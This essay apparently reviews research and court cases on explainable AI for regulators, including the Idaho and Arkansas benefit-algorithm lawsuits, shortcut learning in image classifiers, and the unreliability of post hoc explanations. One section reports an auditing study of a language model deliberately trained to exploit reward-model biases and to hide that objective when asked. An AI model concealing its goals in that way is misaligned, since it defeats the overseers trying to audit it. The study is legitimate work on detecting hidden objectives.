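The likelihoods usually come from intuition. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why the pattern behind them should hold. Explanation methods address the first problem by describing the rule. The legal question is usually whether the rule is justified, and people judge that from the description by asking whether the rule makes sense to them.

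People can often use intuition to judge whether a model's reasons make sense. Doctors could reject a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients, because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But Selbst and Barocas consider a case in which the model relied on skin cancer instead. Doctors would have had no intuitive reason to expect skin cancer to matter, but that alone would not have justified dismissing the pattern.

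People also invent plausible stories too easily. In a well-known demonstration of LIME, a model that was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. The obvious story is that photographers find wolves in snowy places. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal had the snow, and had to look it up. A story about huskies in the snow would have been just as convincing. This is a good reason to think that a failing system has a fairly high chance of producing a reason that looks sensible.

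A study found that workers who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The chief analytics officer of the company involved suggested that installing a browser showed that someone was an informed consumer. The legal scholar Pauline Kim thinks the pattern might reflect an unobserved trait or be a coincidence. She would make it illegal to use a model that disadvantages a protected group if nobody can tell a convincing story about its features. Selbst and Barocas point out that computer scientists tend to do the opposite and keep a strange feature unless it is obviously wrong. Either approach lets people decide strange cases without checking whether the pattern is real. A model can be closely related to job performance even if none of its features is, as long as it predicts a sensible target and is statistically valid.

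Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people wouldn't think of. The better it gets at this, the closer an official's situation is to the middle row of the table, where she can't learn much from either kind of reason.

Selbst and Barocas therefore propose that developers document why the rules are what they are. The record would cover the developers' goals and constraints, the choices they made as a result, and how people use the outputs. One lender might predict default and another might predict profit. A predatory lender could use an ordinary default prediction to find people in underserved communities who would accept an inflated interest rate. A list of the model's features would not reveal the lender's goal or how it uses the predictions. Documentation is an improvement, but it mostly shows that the developers took care. The official who wrote the address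 rule could document it thoroughly whether or not the rule works.

### The link between model and world

A philosophical debate about scientific models supports the claim that understanding a model doesn't show how it relates to the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject "link uncertainty". The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, has completely transparent rules. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and any coin with more than 70% of its neighbours of the other kind moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model showed that mild preferences *could* segregate a city. No one knew whether they had done so in any real city until researchers tested the idea many years later and found only limited support.

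Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque. The first identifies melanoma from photographs of skin, and dermatologists already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. The second, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. This suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. Given five pictures of each person from dating websites, the third network could tell which of two men identified as gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although they reported that the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating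 photographs. Opacity cannot explain the difference between these cases, which Sullivan attributes to the amount of outside evidence connecting each network to its subject.

Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects to the comparison with Schelling. Jensen argues that machine learning models are empirically grounded but lack an account of the causes behind the patterns they find, a gap Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". Both authors write about scientific understanding, but the distinction is useful to a regulator. In world A, a check on outcomes would establish that address changes go with fraud, even if nobody knew why. That would be enough to support a claim about how well the system predicts fraud in this agency this year, but not to predict whether the pattern will survive a housing crisis that forces honest people to move.

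### Trust without transparency

If evidence about the world is what counts, a regulator may not need explanations. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends computational reliabilism, which adapts Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán argues that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it, whether or not the person can see inside the system. A system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time over an appropriate range of cases. Scientists trust microscopes partly because of the optics and partly because trained people use them and a community checks the results. Durán proposes three corresponding types of "reliability indicator": technical performance, the soundness of the science that went into the system, and scrutiny by researchers and other communities.

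Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add an argument against relying on explanations at all. If a second algorithm explains an opaque one with a heat map or a decision tree, the user needs a reason to believe that explanation, and the second algorithm may be just as opaque as the first. Explaining the second with a third would only repeat the problem. This is a serious difficulty for post hoc methods, but not for a rule that people can read for themselves. Even for post hoc methods the regress can stop, because someone can test how often the second algorithm's output, ỹ, agrees with the first's, ŷ. Reliabilists in particular should accept a good test record as a reason to trust the second algorithm.

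Durán's main example shows that reliability takes more than high accuracy. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people whom the authorities had convicted or were looking for. The network separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently learned something about the original groups. Durán nonetheless holds that the network's output does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. In a talk in *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos* ("towards an epistemology of algorithms"), Durán lists problems that the accuracy figure does not reflect. The network has to put everyone into one of two classes, and it does not take into account what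 is known about the social and economic background of crime or the presumption of innocence.

A regulator would probably find this theory hard to apply because, as Durán concedes, it has no complete account of which indicators matter most or what to do when they conflict. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, present this openness as an advantage, since people can add indicators and reorder them to suit the case. But it would also let a provider emphasise whichever indicators make its product look good. The comparison with microscopes is also open to question. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the grounds for trusting deep learning cannot be reduced to those for trusting instruments or to those for trusting experts. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has pointed out that a system that is right nearly all the time can still make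 appalling mistakes.

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that an algorithm's reliability is enough to decide what to do. Even when a doctor has good reason to believe an algorithm's diagnosis of cancer, the doctor still has to decide with the patient whether to treat it.

### Validation first

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) apply a similar idea to policy in *Beyond Explainability*. They want regulators to make validation central, with tests before and after deployment and independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems. They argue on practical grounds that validation works even on models nobody can interpret, because it checks outcomes, and that it gives regulators a benchmark to enforce. They add that explaining a complicated model can be expensive or make it less accurate, and that a bad explanation can be worse than none because it may persuade people to follow bad advice. This policy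 is clearly right in worlds A and B, because regulators can tell the two worlds apart by checking who committed fraud but not by reading the explanations.

They sort systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. A system that is neither is "non-valid opaque", and they would sometimes ban these outright. An explainable system that has not passed validation is "pre-valid explainable". They consider such systems unsuitable for high-stakes uses and suggest trying them out under a regulator's supervision. If regulators adopted this view, a lender could not use a clear explanation to excuse a missing test. However, the label "pre-valid" is too favorable because it suggests that the system will eventually be validated, and an explainable system may not work at all, like the address rule in world B.

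The policy also depends on what counts as validation. Selbst and Barocas note that practitioners distrust validation, because a model can do well on held-out data and disappoint in practice for many reasons. Testing a model against the wrong target, such as health costs instead of health needs, is worse. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel in effect reply by widening the term to cover fairness and compliance with the law. But to check whether a lender used a forbidden ground, an official has to find out what the model relied on, so explanations are still needed. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel accept part of this, writing that validation must not become an excuse for opacity and that developers should invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. They also leave open how far anyone can assess validity in systems that keep changing.

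As a compromise, an agency could attach some of the missing information to each decision. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) argues that understanding a model's behaviour may not be enough to tell whether it is wrong, and recommends also telling people how uncertain its predictions are. A letter telling a flagged claimant that 15% of people like her turn out to be fraudsters would be far more useful than one that mentioned only her addresses. But the agency could send the same letter in world B, where the figure would be false. Someone has to check the uncertainty estimate against outcomes, just as they would the prediction.

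### What statistics cannot settle

The best case for explanations doesn't depend on their showing that a system works. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat explanation as one of three ways to hold a system to account, along with statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees. Guarantees are best where possible, as in encryption, but few real decisions are defined precisely enough for them. Statistical evidence suits problems where people can define a good outcome exactly and where it is acceptable to wait until there are some bad outcomes to count. Explanation suits problems that nobody has fully specified or whose inputs may be wrong. Statistics on overall performance also cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular case. An appeals officer who knows that 15% of flagged claimants are fraudsters still doesn't know whether the woman in front of her is one.

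They would demand an explanation only when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it, when knowing that it was mistaken would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect a mistake. The last condition makes explanation a tool for investigating a suspicion rather than for certifying a system, which is sensible if absurd reasons are more informative than reasonable ones. American discrimination law sometimes starts with a suspicion too. In areas such as employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to oblige the decision-maker to explain itself.

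Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, reply that post hoc explanations have very little value for legislators and policymakers who want transparency. They recommend interpretable models where appropriate, and would rather openly accept some loss of accuracy than rely on what they call "fool's gold". Their proposal would prevent explanations from misdescribing the model, but it would not show whether the model works, since the address rule is already interpretable in both worlds.

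An interpretable rule would still help a claimant whose file is wrong, just as it would help the loan applicant with the misrecorded debt. Suppose the agency flags a woman for four changes of address when she has moved once. In either world A or world B, she would see the mistake as soon as she read the reason for her flag. She could not learn of it from the agency's accuracy figures, even if they were excellent.

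## Faults that explanations have revealed and faults they have missed

A fault in a decision rule is harder to find than a wrong entry in someone's file. The best evidence on whether explanations help people find such faults comes from two American lawsuits over disability benefits, several studies of image classifiers, and an experiment in which teams searched a language model for a planted fault.

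### Idaho's secret spreadsheet

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for care that lets disabled adults in Idaho live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor records each person's needs on a form, and software uses the answers to set a limit on that person's care budget. Around 2011 and 2012, many of these budgets fell sharply. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023), a statement to a US Senate committee by a lawyer for the people affected, describes a man whose budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000. When Eppink asked how the state calculated budgets, its lawyers replied that the method was a trade secret. Thirteen people sued, in what became *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and within weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the system.

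The software turned out to be a set of formulas in the hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the calculation for one woman. The spreadsheet started everyone at a fixed sum, in her case $24,476.75. It subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted for her other needs to reach a total. This is the same kind of rule as the lender's points system, and the full list of amounts is a complete and faithful account of how the software reached her budget.

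The list was nonetheless little help in finding out what had gone wrong. People could not learn from it why their budgets had fallen since the previous year, because the state had rerun its statistical analysis and changed the amounts. According to Eppink, none of the officials who testified could explain why the new formulas cut some budgets so severely, and each named a colleague who might know. The worst faults were in the data behind the amounts, and the list contained nothing about that data.

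The plaintiffs needed the state's working papers to find those faults. The court's *Preliminary Injunction* covered summaries of the statistical method and the data used in the regressions that had produced the amounts. The plaintiffs hired a statistician, a specialist in allocating Medicaid resources and an expert on developmental disability to read the material. The state had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them.

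The court put the share of records that went unused at 66%, which is roughly right if the first 1,300 lost are left out of the count. Of all 3,512 records, 79% went unused. The state replied that the remaining sample was still large enough to be statistically significant. That defence would be reasonable if the lost records resembled the remaining ones, but the state's own analyst found that one populous region was substantially underrepresented. The court also took the number of known errors as a sign that there were others nobody had noticed.

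Bad data made it likely that the formulas were bad, but did not prove it. The budgets themselves provided stronger evidence. One official estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them, and the analyst estimated up to 10%. Under an earlier procedure that let staff reconsider budgets, they had raised 62% of those they reviewed. People with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to ask for a review, so this is not an error rate for the whole programme. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The court answered that hundreds of people could still have too little.

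The state had never checked how many people that was. An official testified that the state had always meant to test the formulas regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit. The court ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated the constitutional right to due process. Since the two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the tool, the court told the parties to agree on a plan that included regular testing.

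The court also dealt with simpler faults. Assessors scored people's abilities in a booklet of about 20 pages and copied the scores onto worksheets by hand, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at their answers but would not let them use the booklet at an appeal hearing, so the court ordered it to give them access to the parts they needed. With the booklet, a participant can show that an assessor added up her scores wrongly, but she would still need the statistician to show that the amounts attached to those scores came from bad records.

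All this took more than $40,000 in expert fees and over 2,000 hours of legal work, and finding the fault did not lead quickly to a better system. *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, a notice from the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers brought the case, says that the state agreed to finish a new budget system by 2020 and then missed a final deadline of 2022. The system was still unfinished in 2024. Eppink describes early figures for a proposed replacement, which showed that in one group, budgets could meet the needs of 23% of people only "somewhat" and of another 23% "not at all". This time the problem was found before launch, because somebody had compared the budgets with what people needed.

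### Arkansas's home-care hours

In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people should get. Nurses had previously used their own judgment. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state, said in its press release *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) that 47% of participants lost hours. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube, went from 46 hours of care a week to 35.

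The algorithm uses about 60 answers from an assessment to sort people into groups through a kind of flowchart, and each group gets a certain number of hours. Its inventor, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, testified at the trial. When Fries worked through Jacobs's assessment, his result did not match that of the software, which had put her in a group for people with less severe needs.

This tested the software's implementation, as the Dutch inspectorate did with OxRec, but on a single case. It worked because the reader knew exactly what the answer should have been. Jacobs's family could not have run this test, and the state agency had not noticed the mistake in ten months of using the software.

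The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), a report on a workshop for lawyers and technical experts, says that the system failed to deal properly with cerebral palsy and diabetes. People discovered this only during litigation, after carefully examining the code and its documentation. The report distinguishes gaps in the framework, the assumptions about what kinds of need exist, from errors in coding it. The software company admitted that it had miscoded cerebral palsy, which anyone with the specification could confirm. It had also used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. Fries did not regard this as an error, and New York used the same version. Comparing the code with a specification can't show whether diabetes should count. That requires finding out whether people with diabetes were getting enough care.

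In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas upheld Jacobs's claim that the state had not given her adequate notice of its reasons, but rejected her claim that it lacked clear standards. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, a state court barred the agency in 2018 from using the method until it had adopted the rule properly, because its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. Both rulings concern what the state had told people, and neither establishes whether a correctly coded version of the method would give people the right amount of care, although Fries says that studies support it.

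The experts at the AI Now workshop thought agencies could have limited some of the harm in the benefits cases sooner by testing the systems' outputs at the start. In Arkansas, if someone competent had sorted a few dozen old assessments by hand and compared the results with the system's, they might well have caught the errors before anyone lost hours of care.

### Shortcuts in images

A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on something that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The snow behind the animals in the LIME demonstration was a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes another, in a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the output, showed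 that the classifier relied on a tag giving the photograph's source, found in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

The researchers suspected from the heat map that the classifier was relying on the tag, and they confirmed this by editing the pictures. The classifier's accuracy on the collection's own test pictures had not revealed the fault, because some of those pictures had the tag too.

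The best-documented medical example comes from the first year of the pandemic, when many groups announced models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way to see what they learned. The usual training data combined 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19, all from one American hospital, with 408 X-rays of patients who had it, taken from scientific papers and websites. Any difference between the two sources therefore also distinguished patients with COVID-19 from patients without it.

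The first sign of a problem was that the models lost half of their predictive performance on outside data, X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. The researchers looked for other explanations for the drop, but simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in the X-ray.

They then used heat maps to see what the models relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. They also frequently highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, along with arrows, image edges and shoulders, all of which differed between the two sources. The researchers also trained another kind of network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. This network changed the lungs, but it often added or removed the letters as well.

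Finally, the researchers edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the letters between the X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and the X-ray of a patient without it. The model's estimated odds that the healthy patient had the disease rose by a factor of about a million, and its odds for the sick patient fell by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the healthy patient's odds by more than the letters did, and none lowered the sick patient's odds by as much.

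DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not deploy such models without explainable AI, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. The Spanish X-rays had already shown that the models were unreliable, and someone who had seen only the maps that highlighted the lungs might have been reassured. Still, the maps added something the outside test could not, because the models could also pick up a patient's sex and position and the direction of the X-ray, cues that carried over to the new hospitals. A model that relied on them could pass an outside test without detecting much disease. The researchers estimate that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

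Once people suspect a shortcut, they can test for it without any explanation of a model's decisions. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that are each used to test whether one suspected cue is enough to separate the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones. Image sharpness and contrast were enough in COVIDx, a popular public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but the tests showed no such shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method tests the data before anyone trains a model on it, but it finds only the shortcuts that someone has thought to build a detective for.

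### Readers who don't know what to look for

Famous demonstrations of explanations exposing shortcuts have a weakness as evidence because people publish the successes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined how well explanations work for someone who does not already suspect a particular fault. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

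The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves so that they would know the right answer in advance. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, and trained a model to estimate bone age from the altered images. They trained other models on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added each signal to images that lacked it and measured how often the model switched to the associated answer. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time. The normal models they used for comparison switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

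The tests covered three kinds of explanation. The feature attributions were heat maps from four methods. Concept activation measures how much an output depends on an idea the user specifies, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heat maps did fairly well. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and anything above 0.75 counts as high, the bone-age maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for normal models that ignored it, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61, so an inspector who relied on them could wrongly conclude that a sound model was using the tag. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was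 there.

Faults are harder to detect when an inspector has only ordinary images without the tag. For this case, the paper compares the maps from a shortcut model with those from a normal one, on the reasoning that the inspector will notice nothing if they look alike. For three of the four methods, the bone-age maps were only weakly similar, with scores from 0.35 to 0.39. This result seems less damaging to explanations than the paper suggests. But an inspector normally has no second model for comparison, so she can't use the difference between the maps to tell that something is wrong.

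*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different way of measuring whether explanations from the two kinds of model differ, and argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. The disagreement may arise partly because a computer can measure a difference across many explanations that a person looking at a few of them could easily miss.

The most relevant part of the work by Adebayo and colleagues is therefore their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

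| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the shortcut model. The only group whose median rating fell below the midpoint had both a warning and concept activation, which tests for an idea the user has already named. The explanations did have some effect, since people with heat maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 and people with no explanation gave it a 4. People with training point ranking gave both models a 3, so the ranking made them doubtful without helping them tell the two apart. Oddly, people who had a warning but no explanation preferred the shortcut model to the normal one.

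A middling rating is probably not enough for a regulator, because an official who feels lukewarm about a model after reading its explanations is unlikely to order its withdrawal. The participants were not specialists defending a patient or a client, and all the models worked on images, so the result may not carry over to a model that works on a welfare agency's spreadsheet. The result does show that earlier successes depended a great deal on somebody knowing what to look for.

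### A hidden objective in a language model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) reported a related test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to give answers that would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, even when users would not want those answers. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models had certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so it added chocolate to unsuitable recipes. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked, so its own account of its behaviour was useless as evidence.

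Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

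As in Idaho, the decisive evidence was in the data behind the system. However, four teams are too few to establish how much access an auditor generally needs. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so comparing them with the fourth does not show which made the difference. They also knew that the exercise contained something to find. A regulator examining an ordinary product does not know whether there is anything to find, and may stop looking sooner.

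### What it takes to find a fault

An explanation can reveal a fault only if the fault shows up in the terms the explanation uses. Idaho's itemised budgets listed needs and dollar amounts, so they could not have shown that most of the records were missing. A heat map can colour the background of a picture but cannot show that the background is blurred, which may be why the maps did so badly on that signal. Omissions are particularly easy to miss. An Arkansas patient could read a full list of the answers that determined her hours and fail to notice that diabetes was not on it.

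A regulator can address this problem by deciding in advance which fault to look for. If it suspects bad data, it should request the records and whatever the provider discarded. If it suspects faulty code, it needs the specification and some worked cases. For heat-map checks of a suspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise using inputs that contain the suspected signal and explaining the particular answer associated with it. If the provider chooses the examples, the regulator may never see one that contains the signal.

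The reader also has to recognise a bad reason. Fries could do this because the algorithm was his own, and a radiologist knows that the letter marking a patient's left side has no bearing on whether the patient has COVID-19. Adebayo and colleagues note that judging whether a signal is spurious takes knowledge of the subject. This is one reason a reassuring explanation is usually weaker evidence than an alarming one. If officials see nothing wrong, the system may be sound, or they may lack a statistician who would have seen the problem.

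Someone then has to test the suspicion, because heat maps raise false alarms and an odd-looking reason can turn out to be a real pattern. Most of the tests in these cases were simple, such as pasting a tag onto a picture of a car, swapping two letters, or sorting one woman's assessment by hand. Staff at the Idaho agency believed that up to 15% of budgets might be inadequate, but they never counted how many were, although they had the means to do so.

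Explanations can miss many faults even when each of these conditions is fairly likely to hold, because all of them must hold. If 60% of faults show in the explanation, readers recognise 60% of those, and someone tests 60% of the faults recognised, only about 22% of all faults will be confirmed. The real percentages are unknown and cannot be estimated from the lawsuits, which include only faults that somebody found. Eppink calls it a lucky coincidence that the Idaho families reached a legal aid lawyer who had time for the case and was naive enough to ask how the state had calculated their budgets.

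## Whether a regulator can trust the explanation it is given

Idaho's list of dollar amounts was at least a true account of how the state had calculated each budget. A regulator that receives a post hoc explanation of an opaque model can't assume that the explanation is true. The provider usually produces the explanation and has an interest in what it shows, and the regulator may have no way to compare it with what the model did.

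### Faithful, plausible and stable explanations

An explanation that is plausible to a reader may not be faithful to the model, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against confusing the two. For example, developers can train a program to write explanations using examples that people wrote. The program learns what a person would say about such a decision, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because faithfulness has legal consequences.

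An explanation is stable if it stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that shouldn't matter, such as correcting a typing error. Stability is easier to measure than faithfulness but can't replace it. If a lender told every refused applicant that their income was too low, its explanations would be stable, but many would be false. And if correcting a typing error makes a model base its decision on debt instead of income, a faithful explanation has to change too. An unstable explanation is therefore a sign that something is wrong with either the explanation method or the model.

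Nobody can directly observe how a large model reaches its output, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, which leaves faithfulness "an open validation problem". One such proxy is Doshi-Velez and colleagues' test of whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs for similar cases. This test can't always distinguish between two mechanisms. If every low earner in the lender's files also rented, a rule about renting would match the outputs of a model that used only income.

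### Several reasons for one refusal

Different explanations of a decision can all be faithful, even when the model is as simple as the lender's points rule. The earlier SHAP table compared the refused applicant with the average applicant, who scores 81. An analyst could reasonably compare her with other applicants in her occupation instead. Suppose that, on average, they earn £30,000, owe £4,000 and have five years in the job, which gives a score of 77.

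| Feature | Contribution compared with all applicants | Contribution compared with her occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −12 | 0 |
| Existing debt | −10 | −12 |
| Years in job | +6 | 0 |
| Total | −16 | −12 |

The main reason for her low score is income in one comparison and debt in the other. Both calculations are correct answers to different questions, and no one can tell from the rule which question the lender should answer.

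The disagreements are larger for complicated models. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained gradient-boosted trees on a standard income dataset and explained the prediction for one person with four methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP and a method based on counterfactuals. The methods divided responsibility for the same prediction among the 12 features in visibly different ways. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the first feature, while the counterfactual method ranked the ninth highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

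Explanations can also differ between models that make nearly the same decisions. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed for a patient on whom they agreed. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. A lender could replace its model with one of similar accuracy and still refuse the same applicant, but give her different advice.

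Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model's decision has no unique true reason. Researchers can rule out bad explanation methods, such as those whose results don't depend on the model, but they have no ground truth to show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. Bordt and colleagues accept the objection that the methods measure different things and so their results don't really conflict. They say this is their point, since someone has to choose what to measure.

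Whether that choice does any harm depends on who makes it. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative if everyone involved has the same goal, as when engineers debug a model or a company builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. Several explanations can help there, because each may reveal something different. A setting is adversarial if the parties' interests conflict, as when an applicant wants to challenge a refusal and the bank wants to defend it. Most legal demands for explanations arise in adversarial settings, where a provider can select or shape its explanations to suit itself. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors would struggle to detect this.

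Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standardised, reproducible procedures over trying to catch providers afterwards. A regulator could specify the method, its settings and the comparison group before seeing any results. That would leave the provider less room to choose a convenient explanation and would make explanations from different lenders comparable, though it wouldn't make the chosen explanation the only correct one.

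In their most worrying example, Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to 96% accuracy on breast cancer data, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels, so that it could learn nothing about cancer. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. The example uses selected patients, so it doesn't show how often this problem occurs. More faithful explanations would not necessarily solve it, because both sets may already describe their models correctly.

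### Small changes to the input

Even a single method applied to a single model can give a different reason after a trivial edit to the text. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with models that classify text. The researchers work at Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances. Their method deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. The word whose removal causes the largest fall counts as the main reason.

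They then edited the texts and checked whether the main reason had changed. Some edits swapped or deleted letters, others deleted words, shuffled them or replaced them with synonyms, and one translated the text into German and back. Six models, three collections of texts and 18 combinations of edit and strength gave 64,800 cases. Two of the models were encoders, an older and smaller kind of language model that many companies still use to sort text. The other four were large language models, which generate text.

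| Edit | Main reason changed, encoders | Main reason changed, large language models |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 47% | 12.5% |
| Deleting words | 83% | 20% |
| Shuffling words | 69% | 22% |
| Synonyms or translation | about 3% | about 2% |

The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did best. Its main reason changed in 8.3% of cases. The encoders' reasons changed in about 47% of cases even when their answers stayed the same. A company using an encoder could therefore make the same decision about two nearly identical documents but highlight different words as the reason.

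The results don't show whether the newer design or the larger size made the difference, because the smallest large language model was more than 50 times the size of either encoder. The texts were film reviews and news stories, so the percentages may not apply to benefit claims or job applications. Some of the changes in the explanations were appropriate, because deleting words at random will sometimes remove the most important one, and a faithful explanation must then name another. Companies moving to larger models will probably get steadier explanations, but the study did not test whether they were more faithful.

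### How many cases an outsider needs

One way to check a provider's explanations is to collect many of them and see whether they fit its decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much evidence this takes. Their auditor could be a regulator without access to the model, or a group of applicants who pool their letters. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the decision and the explanation for each.

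A local explanation can be treated as a simple rule combined with a region, the set of cases the rule covers. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that its model refuses people who earn £28,000 to £32,000 and owe £9,000 to £11,000. The region is everyone within those ranges, and the rule is that the model refuses them all. The applicant's own refusal can't show whether this is true, because it fits the rule however the model treats everyone else. To check the explanation, an auditor needs to see decisions about other people in the region.

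If the region holds a share λ of all cases, a random sample of n cases will contain about nλ from the region. A sample of 100 will therefore give the auditor about ten to check when λ is a tenth. If λ is a millionth, the auditor needs a million cases to expect one from the region, and even then has a 37% chance of getting none. The auditor would need dozens of cases from the region to distinguish a rule that is wrong for 5% of it from one that is wrong for 20%.

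Combining weak evidence from thousands of regions doesn't always get around this, even though an auditor wants to know only the overall share of bad explanations. Showing this was the main difficulty in the proof. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed models for which a few cases from a region give no information about whether its explanation is good, so combining many such regions gives no information either.

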